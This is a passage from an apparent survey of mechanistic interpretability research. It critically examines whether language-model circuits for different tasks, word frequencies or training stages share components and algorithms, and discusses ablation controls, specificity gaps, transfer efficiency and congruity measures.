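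GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours in the question but is right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

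Some improvement was expected, because the intervention on the inhibition heads specified which colours were wrong. The changes in the mover heads are more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the IOI circuit would predict. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works on very different inputs. In the unmodified model, however, the inhibition heads did slight harm, since patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium relies on this connection when it names colours without the intervention.

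To check that such a large overlap is unusual, Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for Greater-Than and for naming a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits also appear in the IOI or Colored Objects circuit. But at least half of the components in the new circuits are MLP blocks, which the researchers had left out of the search for the first two circuits, so it is fairer to compare only the attention heads.

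| Pair of tasks | Heads of the smaller circuit that are also in the larger |
|---|---|
| Colored Objects and IOI | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Capitals and IOI | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Capitals and Colored Objects | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Greater-Than and Colored Objects | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Greater-Than and IOI | 3 of 9 (33%) |

IOI and Colored Objects still have the most in common, but by a smaller margin. The capitals task shares four heads with them. All four are mover heads, which are probably used in many tasks that require moving information from an earlier word to the end of the prompt.

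The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects shrinks in larger models. The two tasks share five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more heads able to do each job, so two tasks can use the same steps without using the same heads.

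*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compares circuits for three obviously related tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months, with other words in between, as in "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." The researchers removed components one at a time as long as the circuit kept 80% of the model's performance. Three heads that appear in all three circuits seem to form a chain. The table shows how much performance the circuit lost without each of them.

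| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% | Links neighbouring members of a sequence |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% | Passes this information to the last token |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% | Promotes the next member |

General-purpose heads could also explain the losses, so the evidence about what each part does matters more. On prompts with months in order but numerals out of order, head 4.4 linked the months to one another but not the numerals, so it responds to a sequence and not just to words of the same type. MLP block 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member. Removing it reduced performance by more than 90%, and for most prompts the model's intermediate predictions contained the right answer only after this block. Head 0.1 is also important in all three circuits, but it is one of the duplicate token heads in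 the published IOI circuit, so its function is probably not specific to sequences.

Lan and colleagues also ablated the heads of each sequence circuit in Llama-2-7B. The model then failed on 96% to 100% of sequences with steps of 1 to 100, and on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating random sets of heads caused failures on 3% to 28% of the sequences and 20% to 33% of the arithmetic problems. Lan and colleagues conclude that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. But any set of heads chosen for its importance is likely to contain more general-purpose heads than a random set. Because all of these prompts involve numbers, we can't tell from these results whether the ablations damaged a mechanism for numbers or the model as a whole. Ablating the same heads on IOI or subject-verb agreement would help to separate the two.

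### Consistency

Li and Subramani designed their experiments to distinguish these explanations. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B. In the main comparison, each prompt's circuit contains the top 10% of units, and the task's consensus circuit S_P contains the units found in at least half of 1,000 such circuits. After ablation, they measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

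A circuit is consistent if the model uses the same parts for different examples of a task. Li and Subramani measure this as

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|,

where C_i is the circuit for prompt i. If 21 of the 24 components in one prompt's circuit belong to the consensus circuit, that prompt contributes 0.875. The contrast between components and neurons under EAP-IG (medians of 88.6% and 3.9%) also appeared under RelP (78.4% and 4.5%).

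Circuits that include most of a model's MLP blocks must share many of them whatever the task, so high component reuse is weaker evidence of a stable mechanism than it seems. Li and Subramani also tracked the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through training, counting only components found in at least 95% of prompts. Reuse was highest at the start, at 44% to 67%, before the model could do several of the tasks. It fell to between 0% and 26% for most of the remaining training, and accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was still near chance for most of that time.

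Consistent parts may also be unimportant, so Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

With activations set to zero, average necessity was 0.56 for component circuits under EAP-IG and 0.11 under RelP, and about 0.5 for neuron circuits under either method. Using a random set from outside the circuit as a control removes the effect of simply making the model smaller, but this control is unreliable for circuits that contain most of the MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit found by EAP-IG contains all 28 blocks, so the random set can't contain any. The other five circuits contain more than half. The measured necessity of these component circuits may therefore be too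 high.

### Specificity

A circuit is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. If Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A when task B's circuit is ablated, then with six tasks the specificity gap is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − (1/5) Σ Δ(A, B), summed over the other five tasks B.

Suppose ablating A's own circuit lowers performance on A by 70 percentage points. If ablating the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 20 points, the gap is 50. If the average drop is also 70, the gap is zero, and A's circuit matters no more to A than the others do on average. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the six tasks.

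| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Mean ablation gave slightly larger average gaps of 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7, in the same order. Neuron circuits are therefore specific but inconsistent, while component circuits are consistent but hardly specific. SAE feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neuron circuits. Their average gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, although the feature circuits had only about a tenth as many units.

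The 5.4-point gap for components under RelP comes entirely from the two Gemma models. Whether a model's component circuits look specific can therefore depend on the discovery method. The likely reason is that, in the Gemma models, EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks, while RelP selects more heads.

Some of the near-zero gaps may also come from removing too much. If accuracy falls to zero whichever circuit is ablated, the gap is zero even if the circuits differ in important ways. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. But from 5% upwards there was little specificity in most cases, so removing too much probably explains only part of the result.

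The average over other tasks can also understate the gap, because ARC Easy counts as an "other" task for ARC Challenge even though both are sets of science questions. Suppose ablating either one's circuit lowers the ARC Challenge score by 60 points, while ablating any of the remaining four circuits lowers it by 10. The average drop for the five other circuits is then 20 points, so the gap is 40, but it would be 50 if ARC Easy were excluded.

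Differences in circuit size make the neuron results harder to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the circuit for the colour questions has about 6,900 neurons and the one for ARC Challenge has about 170. Removing the colour circuit could hurt its own task more than removing the other circuits does just because it is much larger. The ARC Challenge result is more convincing, because removing those 170 neurons reduced accuracy on that task by more than half, while removing the other tasks' circuits, all larger, reduced it by less than a third on average. IOI is the only task whose accuracy did not change when its own neuron circuit was ablated.

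### Splitting two circuits into shared and exclusive parts

A low specificity gap could still hide a few parts that matter to one task alone. Li and Subramani therefore divided each pair of circuits into three sets:

- shared core: S_A ∩ S_B
- A-only: S_A without S_B
- B-only: S_B without S_A

Li and Subramani ablated each set separately, but only for components, and only those found in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts (P = 100%). On every task except addition, ablating the core caused the largest drop, and ablating the A-only set damaged other tasks about as much as its own, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and the colour questions, ablating the A-only set also did little more damage than ablating a matched random set. Li and Subramani suggest that the A-only components are either noise from the discovery method or relevant parts that can't support the task alone.

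The strict threshold is another possible explanation. A component found in all 1,000 addition circuits and 999 of the IOI circuits would count as addition-only, even though the model may need it just as much for IOI. Repeating the split at a lower threshold, or requiring exclusive parts to be rare in the other task, would test this.

For addition, by contrast, removing the components exclusive to its circuits eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. This is the clearest sign of a task-specific part in the component circuits. In the Llama models, the addition circuits contain all the MLP blocks on almost every prompt, while the other circuits leave some out. The addition-only set in these models therefore probably includes several whole MLP blocks that contribute more to arithmetic than to the other tasks.

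Li and Subramani also found that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads. The circuit with the fewest MLP blocks has about 16, so 14 is close to the most that all six could share. If each circuit's MLP blocks were chosen at random, only about three would appear in all six. The same blocks therefore recur much more often than the small number available would explain.

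The three heads attend to different parts of the text. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the start of the text and only 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it often seems to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Head 9.21 divides its attention almost evenly between the start and the body, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Head 15.18 sends 74% of its attention to the body. About a third goes to the digits in addition problems, and nearly half goes to the truth values in Boolean expressions or the names in IOI prompts.

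Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the core consists of general-purpose machinery. The attention sink fits this description well, but head 15.18 could equally be part of a common algorithm that finds the relevant words and moves them to the end. The attention patterns come from 16 prompts per task and don't show what the heads output or how the model uses it. Li and Subramani left the 14 MLP blocks for future work.

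### A shared trunk for judging text

Developers often use language models to grade text, but a model's verdict can depend on the answer format. For instance, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two sentences as 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* traces the circuits for rating and for classifying the same texts in five models. According to the paper, the part shared by both tasks, called the "Latent Evaluator", judges the text, and the parts exclusive to each task, called "Task Formatters", turn that judgement into a number or a word.

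The circuits also overlapped between different kinds of judgement, such as grammar and the sentiment of a review. In Gemma 3 12B, circuits from two halves of one task's data overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks, so the researchers conclude that sampling noise did not produce the shared trunk. This is reasonable, but noise usually hides overlap instead of creating it. The comparison also can't show that the trunk is specific to judging, because circuits from two halves of one dataset would share general-purpose parts too.

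A better test is their comparison with tasks that depend mainly on factual knowledge. They set the trunk's activations to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge.

| Model | Trunk | Intact model | Without the trunk | Without a random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
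| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head, 9 MLP blocks | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLP blocks | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 MLP blocks | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLP blocks | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In four of the models, removing the trunk hurt performance on five sets of factual questions less than removing random parts did, with one small exception in Llama. In these models, removing parts of the trunk made judgement collapse on every rating task. The researchers infer that the trunk is a specialised system for judging text.

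The two larger models in this group support that conclusion best, because they lost hardly any accuracy on factual questions. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each lost about 30 points on clinical knowledge, so their trunks clearly contribute to other tasks as well. The random sets are also an uneven baseline, because they could come from any layer outside the trunk and some layers matter far more than others. In Qwen2.5 14B, where each random set had only two MLP blocks, the standard deviation over three trials was 31 points. Random sets from the same layers as the trunk would be a fairer control.

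In Gemma 3 12B, removing only the trunk's three heads lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. The same method therefore found a fairly specialised trunk in some models, but one that also supports factual knowledge in Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers also checked whether the trunk carries the same judgement in both formats. They recorded its activations on a prompt that called for five stars and inserted them into a classification prompt that called for a negative answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed the answer to positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. Across all models, though, it changed most answers in only 7 of 24 combinations of model and task. The researchers attribute the failures to the Task Formatters, which may not work with the inserted activations. The trunk's activations could instead be specific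 to the format in those cases, but the researchers consider this less likely because adjusting a single direction within the trunk still changed the model's output.

### Controls that separate the two readings

A component can be both part of an algorithm that two tasks share and general infrastructure. A mover head, for example, can be an essential step in choosing a name and also help with many other tasks that involve copying. Li and Subramani point out that models may generalise well because they reuse such parts. An experiment can establish how widely the model depends on them. If two tasks share an algorithm, removing its core should hurt both and mostly spare tasks that don't need that algorithm, whereas removing general infrastructure should hurt almost every task.

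The drops below, in percentage points, are invented. The last two columns show what a researcher might find for unrelated tasks under each reading.

| Ablated set | Task A | Task B | Unrelated tasks if the core is a common algorithm | Unrelated tasks if it is infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 70 | 65 | 12 | 66 |
| Random set matched to the core | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| A-only | 35 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
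| B-only | 7 | 30 | 6 | 6 |

Subtracting the random set's effect leaves 60 points for task A and 54 for task B, an average of 57. For unrelated tasks, the remainder is 3 points under the first reading and 57 under the second. The core's specificity gap is 54 points under the first reading and zero under the second. Testing only tasks A and B would not distinguish the two readings.

The unrelated tasks must differ from A and B in the supposed algorithm, but some should share their answer format. Under RelP, the circuits for the colour questions and the two sets of science questions have Jaccard indices of 0.46 to 0.86, perhaps because all three require the model to choose a labelled answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes the same difficulty in its own experiments, where heads selected on symbolic problems also affected problems in ordinary language.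 Both kinds of problem end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might combine evidence in both cases or only help to produce a yes/no answer. Testing the core on an unrelated yes/no task, and on the original task with a different answer format, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Random sets should match the core in layers and in the number of heads and MLP blocks. Even matched sets will usually contain less important parts than the core, because the discovery method selected the core for its large effects. The circuit of an unrelated task, cut to the same size, is a stricter control. If removing that circuit hurts performance on task A as much as removing the core does, the core is no more important to A than parts selected for something else. When the core includes most of the MLP blocks, no matched set will exist, but the researcher can compare smaller pieces of the core.

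Ablating the exclusive parts separately shows whether each task needs components of its own. A small drop in performance is hard to interpret because backup components may take over. Accuracy can also stay the same while the model becomes much less confident in the right answer, so it helps to report the logit difference too. It also helps to ablate the core and the exclusive part together. If the combined drop is much larger than the sum of the two separate drops, each part was probably compensating for the loss of the other.

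A shared head should also do the same job in both tasks. One can check which words it attends to, which tokens its output promotes and which later components use that output. Merullo and colleagues checked the mover heads, which attended to names in one task and colours in the other and promoted whatever they attended to. They also tested the duplicate token and induction heads on random repeated text and showed that these heads detect repetition outside both tasks. This supports a shared step, but it also suggests that many other tasks could use that step.

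MLP blocks have no attention pattern, so one has to look at the neurons or features inside them. Li and Subramani found little overlap between the neuron circuits of different tasks, which could mean that shared blocks compute different things for each task. But two prompts for the same task also tend to use different neurons, so low overlap between tasks supports this interpretation only if it is clearly lower than the overlap within each task.

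## Testing whether different circuits carry out the same computation

Circuits found under two conditions may share few parts and still compute the same thing, because a trained network often has several parts that can do the same job. Low overlap is therefore a reason to test for separate mechanisms, but researchers need other evidence to claim that the mechanisms differ.

### Why a model can have many valid circuits

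The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name mover heads fail, are one example of this redundancy. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite others. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation between attention heads the Hydra effect. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that when Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several parallel routes write the answer, each taking it from a different part of the text.

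Redundancy makes a pruning method such as ACDC sensitive to tiny differences between conditions. Suppose either of two routes, P and Q, is enough to perform the task, and ACDC deletes any edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than 0.001. Removing P first might raise the divergence by 0.0009 on common words and 0.0011 on rare ones. ACDC would then delete P and have to keep Q on common words, but on rare words it would keep P and could delete Q, because P is enough without it. The two circuits would contain different routes, although the model treats both kinds of word in almost the same way.

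In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this ambiguity by checking every possible explanation of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They enumerated its subnetworks and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they also found several ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the activations.

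Méloux and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. XOR has more than one natural algorithm. For example, a network could compute whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combine the results, or it could check for the first input without the second and the second without the first. To test a candidate, they replaced the activations of neurons that supposedly store an intermediate value with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed every such test, each in several different places in the network.

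So two circuits found under different conditions may be two of the many valid circuits for one behaviour, and even if they are identical, that doesn't establish which algorithm they carry out. The networks are very different from language models, though. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a subnetwork only has to get four cases right. A circuit for IOI has to work on thousands of sentences, which should rule out many candidates. But researchers usually accept a circuit that reproduces 80% or 85% of the model's performance, and many of those candidates can meet that lower standard.

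Méloux and colleagues point out that if an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people change it, several explanations can coexist without this being a problem. A claim that two tasks use distinct mechanisms must meet a higher standard, because it is about how the model itself works.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in real language models, using a copying task whose rule never changes. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data. They used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length, since rare words tend to be longer. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced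 the repeated words with random ones from the same band.

They ran ACDC on four bands and on a control condition that mixes the bands in proportion to how common the words are. With three fresh samples of words per condition and five models, this gave 75 circuits. The table shows the mean Jaccard index for pairs of circuits and the share of the full circuit's accuracy that remains when only the edges common to all five conditions are kept.

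| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy kept by edges in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

New words from the same frequency band change the edges ACDC finds nearly as much as words from another band do. Word frequency still has some effect, since the bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero in every model. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet these circuits worked about equally well on one another's prompts. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from the same band was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own sample. This is good evidence that many of the edges in any one circuit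 are replaceable.

The bands share more of what matters than the bottom row of the table might suggest, because that row includes only the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. When Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept edges found in at least three of the five, they recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit in the four larger models. Edges found in only one band are therefore unnecessary once the widely shared ones are included. These single-band edges gave an accuracy of zero on their own, and they are also unstable, since 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of the three samples.

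### Transfer efficiency

An edge found for only one band could still do something special for that band. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's edges to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Writing gain(b→b′) for the gain on band b′ from the edges of band b, and averaging over the four other conditions, they define

transfer efficiency = average gain(b→b′) / gain(b→b).

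A transfer efficiency of 100% means the added edges help other bands as much as their own, and a value near 0% means they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70m. Random sets of the same number of edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

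It is less certain which edges these figures describe. The added edges are defined as those found in only one condition. But in every model, adding the own-band gain to the strict core's accuracy gives almost exactly the complete circuit's accuracy, and adding the other-band gain instead gives a value within about a percentage point of the complete circuit's accuracy on other bands. This would be expected if the added edges were all those in the band's circuit outside the core, including edges it shares with two or three other conditions. The transfer efficiency would then show that whole circuits transfer well, which is still informative, but not that the exclusive edges do.

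The ratio also depends on how poorly the core performs. In both Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b, the own-band gain exceeds the other-band gain by 0.023. Because the own-band gain is only 0.122 in the small model but 0.756 in the large one, the same difference gives transfer efficiencies of 81% and 97%. The higher percentages in larger models therefore don't mean that the circuits transfer better. The absolute loss is a clearer measure, and it is about two or three percentage points in all five models when circuits move to another band.

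That average combines different results for the two directions. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands had only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. They may be right, but the smaller circuits could also lack something that only rare words need. Comparing circuits of equal size would help decide between these explanations.

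### Three ablations

The small advantage on a circuit's own band could come from how the researchers ablated the remaining edges, so they repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. Each cell below gives the accuracy gain on the circuit's own band, then on the other bands.

| Model | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
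| Pythia-160m | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude from the zero-ablation results that the advantage is a by-product of resample ablation. The results for Pythia-160m support this conclusion, since its circuits still gained 12.7 points and the gain was equal on all bands. The results for the three largest models are much weaker evidence, because zero ablation left those models' circuits close to chance, and a gain of 0.001 is too small to show an advantage of the size seen before.

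Under mean ablation, the own-band gain exceeded the other-band gain by 0.048 to 0.069 in the three largest models, a larger difference than under resample ablation. Transfer efficiency across all models ranged from 66% to 96%. These differences are weak evidence of specialisation, because none was statistically significant and the core was nearly useless in those three models under mean ablation. But they don't support the view that only resample ablation produces an advantage and, if anything, point the other way.

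### Swapping activations between bands

Circuits could also work on one another's prompts while representing the information differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. They took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, inserted it into the run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands when they swapped at the most effective layer. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

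This result is impressive but limited, because the most effective layer came late in the network, and in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m it was the last one. By that point the residual stream probably contains the answer in the form that the output layer uses. The swap would have worked just as well if the model had used separate sets of heads to find rare and common words, provided both wrote the answer in this form. So the intervention shows that the bands share a format for the answer near the output. Swaps between bands at middle layers, where the model is still locating the target, would give more evidence about how the model finds it.

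The researchers did find one real effect of frequency on processing, which is that the model settles on its final prediction later for rarer words. They decoded its intermediate state after each layer and found that it settled 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78% to 90% for rarer ones. Late MLP blocks contribute slightly more for rarer words, but the cause of the delay is unknown.

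### A case with two known mechanisms

To check that their test could detect specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task in which they expected to find it. A token at the start of each prompt determines which of two rules applies. The model must either find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers impaired only the memorised answers.

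They ran their usual analysis on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 0.577, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 0.5. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

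The analysis can therefore distinguish two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might differ much less, for example by using different heads for the same few steps, and the control doesn't show whether the analysis would detect that difference. The researchers also didn't run the interchange interventions on these models, which would have shown whether that test can distinguish two mechanisms.

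### How far the result reaches

A second experiment used subject–verb agreement, with nouns from three frequency bands of matched word length. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and the edges shared by at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band, of 1.9 percentage points. But circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and in Pythia-410m they overlapped more. The circuits therefore showed little apparent specialisation that the transfer tests could have disproved. Transfer from rarer to more common words was also no longer the easier direction in four of the five models.

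Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They studied one family of models and two simple tasks, and varied only word frequency. The smallest advantage their transfer test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so two bands that used an edge at different positions would look the same. Their comparison would also miss differences between the features inside a component.

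They also distinguish three possible reasons for the different circuits. ACDC may give unstable results, several small subgraphs may be equally valid, or the intact model may use several independent routes in parallel. Their experiments directly support the first two. Establishing the third would require ablating several of the circuits together in the intact model and checking whether the behaviour persists until all of them are ablated.

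### One algorithm in different heads

A circuit's parts can change during training while the model's behaviour stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160m, individual heads changed roles while performance on the tasks hardly changed. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week, lost this role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 was taking it on.

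To find out whether the algorithm for IOI had changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked it out at the end of training. The main path was broadly the same as in GPT-2 small, and copy suppression heads added to the last step by lowering the score of the repeated name. At earlier checkpoints, the researchers identified the heads that filled each role by testing their behaviour, whatever their position in the network. They then measured how much of each step ran through those heads:

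share of a step = effect of ablating the heads in that role / effect of ablating every component that could influence the same step.

For example, if ablating everything before the name movers lowered the logit difference by 2.0 through its effect on them, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.4, the S-inhibition heads' share would be 70%.

Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly stable and were mostly above 50%. The name mover and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the final step. None of the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters showed a sharp change when individual heads swapped roles. This is better evidence of a constant algorithm than a list of heads, because it depends on what the heads do. However, up to half of some steps remains unexplained, and another mechanism could appear and disappear within that part.

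The algorithm also varied a little between models. Pythia-160m doesn't use duplicate token heads for IOI, while the larger models do. Copy suppression heads help the Pythia models with the task, but they push GPT-2 small away from the right answer. Tigges and colleagues caution that algorithms might be less stable on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared agreement circuits in Gemma 2B using English and Spanish inputs, which have almost no words in common. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, these circuits include a direction in the model's activations that represents grammatical number in both languages. Such a direction is evidence that the circuits share a representation, which overlap between components can't show. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà found only one circuit per language in one model, so it is unclear how much of any difference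 between the circuits was noise.

The same behaviour can also come from different computations. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), as described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that models can produce repetitions that look alike but arise in qualitatively different ways. Researchers who compared only outputs would have treated these as one phenomenon. This is a reason not to assume that every difference between circuits is noise.

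### Comparing models without matching their parts

Matching heads by role, as Tigges and colleagues did, requires a good understanding of the circuit. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. Since many circuits can implement the same algorithm, they consider it a mistake to compare just one circuit with another. They call two algorithms interpretively equivalent if every model that implements either one also implements the other.

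Nobody can list every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva create a sample. They take a model and alter components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then ask whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set of representations into the other with less error. After n rounds, with one such comparison for each model per round, the score is

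congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own version was at least as close. With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the own version is closer in 19 of them, congruity is 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1, so the models are easy to tell apart. If it is closer in 11, congruity is 0.9, and the representations give almost no clue that the models are different.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting. They compiled each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how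 closely two algorithms were related.

On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found somewhat different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in their training data and in how their layers are arranged, and either difference could make the representations dissimilar even if the algorithm were the same. A harder test would compare models from the same family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same algorithm. Some pairs also didn't fit the pattern. For example, Pythia-160m was more similar to GPT-2 Medium than expected, and the reason is unclear.

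The method can also compare two tasks within one model. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mainly on syntax, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions. These results are suggestive, but the overall score of 0.48 is already above the average for two different ways of sorting a list, so it's hard to say what level would count as a shared algorithm.

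The method still requires a circuit for each model or task, because researchers need to know which components they can safely alter. If the circuit omits something important, the altered versions may not implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar representations imply similar algorithms only up to a margin, which grows with the variety of circuits that can implement each algorithm. An algorithm described as loosely as "find the right name and copy it" would have a wide margin, so similar representations would be weak evidence of similar algorithms.

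Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare the functions that two networks compute, using only their weights. They can do this because they study networks that multiply values together instead of applying the usual non-linear functions. One layer of such a network computes

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is then a polynomial in the inputs, and the polynomial's coefficients form an array known as a tensor. Tensor similarity is the cosine between two such tensors A and B:

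similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

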